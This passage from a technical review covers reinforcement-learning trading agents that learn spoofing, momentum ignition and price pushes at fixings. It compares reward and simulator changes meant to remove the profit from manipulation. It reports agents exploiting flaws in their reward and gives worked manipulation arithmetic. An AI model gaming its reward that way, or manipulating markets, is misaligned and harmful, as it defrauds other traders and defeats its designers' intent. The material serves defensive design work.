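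Research on spoofing, where a trader places orders and cancels them before anyone can fill them, suggests the same conclusion. Byrd (2022) found that an agent can learn to spoof by accident when it trades among traders who watch the order book. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models spoofing as a reinforcement-learning problem, with the spoof's effect on the market built in.

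### Pushing prices in 817 prediction markets

Simulated traders respond as their programmer decided. To see how people respond, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, moved real prices in 817 prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. The markets were on Manifold, whose users trade an internal currency that they could convert into donations to charity. In each market, the researchers chose at random whether to buy until the price had risen by five percentage points, buy the opposite contract until it had fallen by five, or do nothing.

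When a price rises after an ordinary purchase, the buyer may have caused the rise or foreseen it. This design assigned bets at random, so they contained no information, and the difference between the groups measures the bets' effect.

| Time after the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | – |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
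| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Random bets were still affecting prices two months later. Rasooly and Rozzi explain part of this with a model in which traders adjust their beliefs towards the market price, which is close to Kyle's idea. In their simulations, a price pushed from 50% to 55% moved back by only about 40% of the push, even when traders learned nothing from the price. When traders fully adopted the price as their belief, it did not move back at all.

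The differences between markets fit this account. Where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, 47% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. People who could consult another estimate had less reason to treat the price as new information. Prices also moved back faster in markets with more traders, closing 33% of the gap in a week where the number of traders was above the median and 17% where it was below.

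Rasooly and Rozzi ran a follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency users could exchange for dollars. They pushed each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72, and got broadly similar results.

The experiment did not show momentum ignition, because the average price moved back towards its old level. In the minimal model, φ was about −0.25 after a week. The platform's pricing rule charges a buyer roughly half of her own push, so someone who pushed a price up by five points and sold out a week later would have lost about 1.25 points per share. The experiment is better evidence for the risk with external holdings, because a push that mostly lasts a week is worth a lot to anyone whose payoff depends on the displayed price.

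### Traders who bet against the move

Other evidence also suggests that the effect of a push usually reverses. In an experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi describe, Colin Camerer placed large bets on particular horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Bucci and colleagues studied US stock orders whose impact also faded, though part of it was temporary impact.

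Traders who sell into a rise work against the trend followers. If they undo a fraction c of the agent's price shift, the profit becomes

[γ(1 + φ − c) − 2η]v²

With the earlier coefficients and a φ of 0.6, a c of 0.2 is enough to remove the $2,000 profit. The trend followers also lose money in this model, because at a φ of 0.6 they buy between $50.10 and $50.16, and the price returns to $50.00 after the agent and the followers sell. Traders who repeatedly lost money this way would probably stop, which would lower φ. The followers in the experiments could not stop because their rules were fixed. Byrd suggests replacing his post-reading trader with one that learns, to find out how much manipulation it takes before that trader ignores the feed.

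An agent trained among simulated trend followers does not always learn to exploit them. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a dealer that quotes prices to buy and sell. Some of the simulated traders bought when the order book held more bids than offers, so the dealer's own bids could have drawn them in. The dealer didn't build up positions to sell to them, and its average holding over 10,000 test runs stayed close to zero. Orders that trade at once made up less than 3% of its volume, and almost all of them were the forced sale or purchase that closed its position at the end.

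This is a weak counter-example, since the set-up left the dealer little room to push the price far. The dealer was penalised for holding inventory, could place at most 20 lots at a time and had to finish with no inventory. Cheridito and Weiss also did not test for manipulation. With 20 lots and all types of trader present, the dealer cancelled 56% of the volume it had placed in limit orders, up from 40% when the other traders acted at random. They suggest it was moving orders to better price levels, which is plausible, but until they are cancelled, those orders also add to the bids that the simulated traders respond to.

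There is little direct evidence of learned momentum ignition in real markets. In the experiments where a program discovered it, the designer chose how many simulated traders there were and how readily they followed. AFM's example of a seller that attracts buyers with its own buy orders is hypothetical. Trading records alone would rarely show whether an agent had ignited momentum, because an agent that bought before a rise and sold into it leaves the same record whether it caused the rise or predicted it. A firm could test this by cancelling a random share of the agent's planned purchases and comparing how the price moved with and without them.

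## Changes to the cost term and the reward, and what each leaves unpriced

A designer who wants to stop an agent from profiting from price moves it causes can change the price formula, the cost of a trade, the way the reward values holdings, or the simulator. The failures described so far suggest six such changes. Each removes only some of the profit from manipulation, and most make ordinary orders more expensive. Few experiments have tested them. Tsaknaki and colleagues, whose agent learned a profitable round trip, leave explicit constraints against manipulation to future research.

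### An impact formula without profitable round trips

The designer can check the price formula before training starts. If a linear formula passes Huberman and Stanzl's test, the agent has no profitable round trip to find, and the trading cycles of Zhou and colleagues' network disappeared under linear impact.

The linear version provides this safety but is less accurate, because measured impact grows more slowly than order size. An agent trained on it pays too little for small orders or too much for large ones.

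The check also covers only the trader's own impact. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a market in which direct manipulation is unprofitable. But the trader's orders change liquidity, which affects how quickly other people's orders arrive. Her market orders attract more limit orders, and the paper notes that a pump-and-dump scheme could exploit this. The check does not cover external holdings either, so the fund's push on the closing price earned $28,000 under a formula that passes it.

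### A higher charge on trading

Raising the temporary coefficient η shrinks a push but does not eliminate it. If the reward uses ten times the true η, the fund's best one-day push falls from 77,000 shares to 7,300 and still scores a profit of $2,700.

The same tenfold coefficient also slows legitimate orders. The risk-averse seller in the Almgren and Chriss example sells 240,000 shares on the first day instead of 458,000. The true temporary cost falls by about $242,000, but the standard deviation of the cost rises from $603,000 to $965,000. The seller is about $325,000 worse off by its own measure, which is expected cost plus weighted variance.

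A linear charge, the same amount for every share traded, can stop a push completely. The first share of a push adds γQ to the value of a holding of Q contracts and pays the half-spread ε twice. A charge of c per share, also paid twice, removes the profit when

c ≥ γQ/2 − ε

For the fund's stock, with a two-cent spread, this gives:

| External holding | Charge per share | Share of the $50 price |
|---|---|---|
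| 480,000 shares | 5 cents | 0.10% |
| 1 million | 11.5 cents | 0.23% |
| 3 million | 36.5 cents | 0.73% |
| 10 million | $1.24 | 2.48% |

The first row is the flat 10-basis-point fee that many simulators already use. The required charge doesn't depend on how slowly the agent trades, because each share moves the price by the same amount at any speed.

For the fund's contract on three million shares, selling a million shares actually costs $145,000, and the charge adds $365,000 to the scored cost, or 36.5 cents a share. If the agent must sell every share, the charge is the same for every schedule, so it does not slow the order. If the agent may leave shares unsold, it will stop selling whenever the penalty for an unsold share is below 36.5 cents. An agent that trades on forecasts would be charged 73 cents a share for buying and then selling, so it would ignore a stock it expected to rise by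 1%, or 50 cents.

By the same arithmetic, the charge does not deter front-loading, because an agent that moves shares from after the fixing to before it trades no more shares in total. To stop front-loading, the charge has to apply only to shares sold before the fixing, and it has to equal γQ, or 75 cents. With the contract, the fund's agent would then sell 500,000 shares on each of the two days. Without the contract, the charge would delay the sale of 79,000 shares, as many as the contract alone would have brought forward. The agent would sell 421,000 shares on the first day and 579,000 on the second, which adds $29,600 in impact costs.

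A linear charge also relies on linear impact. A charge works only if the cost exceeds the gain at every trade size. Under the square-root law, the earlier push of 50,000 shares, which gained $240,000 on the contract, would still leave the fund about $197,000 after trading costs and the 36.5-cent charge. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) compares the same gain and cost for contracts on real-world events.

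Other terms in the reward can cancel the cost term. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) uses a reward with a cost proportional to the change in the agent's position. Its "manipulator", much like the one Aldridge and colleagues trained, also receives a bonus proportional to that change. The formula divides the cost, but not the bonus, by recent volatility, so when volatility is high enough the bonus exceeds the cost and the two terms together reward the agent for trading.

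### Holdings valued without the agent's own impact

An agent that slowly buys a million shares of the fund's stock has a paper gain of $125,000 before the spread and temporary impact. If the designer values the shares at the average price the agent would get by selling them all, the agent breaks even. If the designer instead subtracts from the market price the full 25 cents that the agent's buying added, the agent has a paper loss of $125,000.

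Both corrections remove the paper gain. Subtracting the whole shift charges an honest buyer 12.5 cents a share, which a later sale would recover. If training discounts later rewards, the recovery counts for less than the charge, so the agent would buy too little.

But the larger deduction is safer when the designer has to estimate γ. It prevents a paper gain as long as the estimate is at least half the true value, whereas the average selling price allows one whenever the estimate is too low. Published estimates of price impact can differ by a factor of two. This problem doesn't arise in a simulator, where the designer knows the shift exactly.

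Valuing holdings at a price that excludes the agent's own impact does not remove gains that arrive in cash. The fund's contract still pays out at the actual close, and a profitable round trip ends with no holdings to value. If trend followers push the price further, the valuation still includes their part of the rise. A short search found no published experiment that trained the same agent on market value and on an impact-free value.

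### External holdings left out of the reward

The manipulator that Shearer and colleagues simulated had a reason to accept trading losses only because its score included its external holdings. Removing those holdings from the score requires no extra computation and no estimate of price impact.

Omitting a holding from the reward is expensive when the holding is a hedge. Suppose the fund sells futures against its unsold shares and reduces the position as it sells. Nearly all the price risk is gone, so the fund does best to sell the million shares in the Almgren and Chriss example in five equal slices, at an expected cost of $662,500. An agent whose reward omits the futures still follows the risk-averse schedule, at an expected cost of $911,000, to avoid a risk the fund no longer bears.

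A designer could instead count the holding only up to the number of unsold shares. A fall in price then raises the value of the hedge by as much as it lowers the value of those shares. In the fund's two-day example, selling half the shares each day is still the cheapest schedule, so the agent has no reason to push the price down. The reward leaves out the contract's other two million shares, which hedge nothing.

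Choosing among trained agents can bring the incentive back. Suppose a firm trains several agents without the contract and, by chance, one of them sells 550,000 shares on the first day instead of 500,000. Its execution costs $11,900 more, but the contract gains $37,500. A firm that ranks its agents by total profit will prefer this one, although its training did not reward pushing the price. If the firm tests the agents on identical simulated prices, the random gains on the contract cancel out of the comparison, and about 14 simulated closes are enough to put the difference two standard errors above zero.

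The firm can also change the holding. *Illiquidity and Derivative Valuation* (2009), which studies option traders who can move the underlying price, finds that calls, puts and forwards with physical delivery do not induce manipulation. Under physical delivery, the parties exchange shares at an agreed price, so no cash payment depends on the closing price. The paper also finds that an issuer can reduce manipulation by announcing the deal, which attracts more liquidity suppliers, or by splitting the product among many investors. However, an execution desk can rarely change the terms of a contract the firm already holds.

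### A charge for the price shift left behind

A designer can charge the agent b dollars for each dollar by which its own trades have moved the price at a chosen moment. Under linear permanent impact, a push that the agent reverses after the fixing leaves no price shift at the end of the episode, so a charge applied then doesn't penalize it. A charge applied at the fixing removes the fund's gain if b is $3 million, the amount the contract gains per dollar of price movement. But that charge equals 75 cents for each share sold before the fixing, and it delays an honest order just as a per-share charge would.

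A charge at the end penalizes round trips that leave the price displaced. In the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, buying over 20 steps and selling in one earned 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ and left the price 14.3 × 10⁻⁴ higher. Setting the charge's coefficient b to 0.36 would make that pattern unprofitable at any trade size.

When impact fades, the charge changes how an honest seller trades. In the order-book model of Obizhaeva and Wang, it affects the schedule as if the seller had b more shares left to sell after the last slice. The table applies this to a sale of a million shares over five days, with an impact half-life of one day, and leaves out the spread.

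| Charge per dollar of shift | Sold on day 1 | Sold on each of days 2–4 | Sold on day 5 | Final shift | Impact cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 286,000 | 143,000 | 286,000 | 10.7 cents | $53,600 |
| $250,000 | 357,000 | 179,000 | 107,000 | 7.1 cents | $58,000 |
| $750,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | −250,000 | 0 | $93,800 |

With the moderate charge, the seller pays only about $4,500 to leave the price 3.6 cents closer to where it started. The heavy charge makes the agent sell 1.25 million shares in four days and buy 250,000 back in the last trade, to lift the price just before the simulator measures it. If the episode ended at the close, that purchase would look like marking the close. A designer who uses this charge should forbid trades in the opposite direction to the order, and the agent would then stop selling before the last day.

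The agent may also collect its gain before the charge applies. On venues that close out leveraged positions automatically, a displaced price can trigger forced sales or transfers between traders. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* points out that an attacker can profit from these sales and transfers without selling the instrument whose price it moved. A short search found no experiment that trained an agent with a charge on the remaining price shift.

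### Training among traders who react

A responsive simulator includes the traders whom an agent's orders would attract. By itself, this makes momentum ignition easier to learn, so the designer also has to remove the profit from it. One method is to simulate each trade twice, with and without the other traders' reaction, and subtract any gain that appears only with the reaction. In the earlier example, buying and selling 100,000 shares made $2,000 with trend followers and lost $4,000 without them. Subtracting the $6,000 difference leaves a loss of $4,000.

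The designer should subtract only the gains that come from the market's reaction to the agent's orders. If the designer removes the losses as well, the score is the result in a market that does not react, and the agent learns nothing from the responsive simulator about traders who detect its order and sell ahead of it.

The designer also has to decide which market reactions to switch off. Impact fades because buyers return after a sale, and their return is itself a reaction. In the fading-impact example, five equal slices cost $55,600 when the price shift halves each day and $125,000 when it never fades. Subtracting the whole difference would penalize the agent for waiting, which is how an honest seller saves money. In the simulator that Aubert and colleagues built for their option dealer, each hedge makes further orders in the same direction more likely for a while, and a separate parameter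 sets how fast the price recovers. A designer could switch off the extra orders that follow the agent's own trades and keep the price recovery.

A short search found recent work that tests responsive training for performance, but none that tests this subtraction. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) trains market makers and execution agents together in a simulated order book. Its execution agent reduced costs by up to 20% of a tick, the smallest price step, compared with trading in equal slices. Performance fell against a more strategic execution opponent. An impact formula with no opponents would leave out this effect.

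Agents trained together can also learn to use price impact as a punishment. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) trained ten pairs of selling agents, which learned to trade at a lower cost to both than if they had competed. It then forced one agent in each pair to make a different first trade, and ran 500 test episodes per pair. The other agent could respond only from the second step, based on the prices it observed. Selling earlier in response punishes the first agent by lowering the price while it still holds shares. An impact cost term charges the punishing agent for its own worse prices but not for the loss it causes the other.

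### The same price shift for different reasons

An honest large order also moves the price. The fund's sale lowers it by 25 cents with or without the contract, and a charge computed from the trades alone is the same in both cases. If the charge is small enough not to affect ordinary orders, a large contract still makes pushing the price profitable. If it is large enough to cancel the contract's incentive, an agent without a contract needlessly delays 79,000 shares.

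The best reply is that a reward only has to remove the gain from the push, not judge why the agent traded. The designer can estimate how far the agent moved the price at the fixing, multiply that by the external holding, and subtract the result from the reward. The deduction is zero for an agent with no contract. The fund's agent keeps the contract in its reward as a hedge but gains nothing by moving the close, so it sells 500,000 shares each day, as it would without the contract. Unlike a general charge on displacement, this deduction does not penalize an honest order.

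The deduction requires an accurate estimate of impact and a complete list of holdings. If the designer's γ is half the true value, the agent still moves about 39,500 shares to the first day. The deduction also leaves out any position held by another desk or bought after training. Removing the gain does not settle the legal question, because Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers trades that are likely to mislead others even if the trader earns nothing from them.

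A reward can instead penalise patterns of conduct. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained a detector on simulated trading records, about 3% of which came from a hand-written spoofing program. The detector scores 20 consecutive actions from 0 to 1 by how much they resemble spoofing. Byrd multiplied the agent's reward for each profitable sale by one minus that score. The agent remained profitable and avoided spoofing, even though spoofing would have earned it more.

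This directly tests a changed reward, but for spoofing in a simulated market, not for pushes or round trips. The detector can recognise only conduct similar to its examples. Byrd's other method is meant to lower the probability of suspicious actions as the agent chooses them, but its formula is flawed. It multiplies an action's expected reward by one minus the score, which makes a suspicious action more likely when the expected reward is negative.

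*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes controls that run alongside each model and enforce limits within milliseconds, with further layers operated by the firm, regulators and auditors. Such controls can block an order without changing the reward, so the agent still has an incentive to find trades that pass them.

The table compares the changes when a designer makes only one of them.

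| Change | Profitable round trips | Push to a fixing | Own impact booked as profit | Drawing in other traders | Cost to honest execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe impact formula | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains | Small or large orders mispriced |
| Higher temporary coefficient | Removed if impact is linear, otherwise smaller | Smaller | Smaller; slow buying still pays | Removed if the coefficient is high enough | Slower orders, more price risk |
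| Linear charge per share | Small trades removed | Removed if reversed later; front-loading remains | Removed for small holdings | Small trades removed | A fee on every share; fewer optional trades |
| Impact-free valuation | Remains | Remains | Removed | Remains | Honest purchases may look too expensive |
| External holdings left out | Remains | Removed in training; selection can restore it | Remains | Remains | Hedges ignored |
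| Charge on the remaining shift | Removed if the price stays displaced and the charge is high enough | Removed only if measured at the fixing | Removed for small holdings if measured at the end | Remains if the agent reverses its trades | Delayed sales, or purchases to restore the price |
| Responsive simulator with subtraction | Remains | Remains | Remains | Removed for the reactions simulated | Two simulations; waiting may look less useful |
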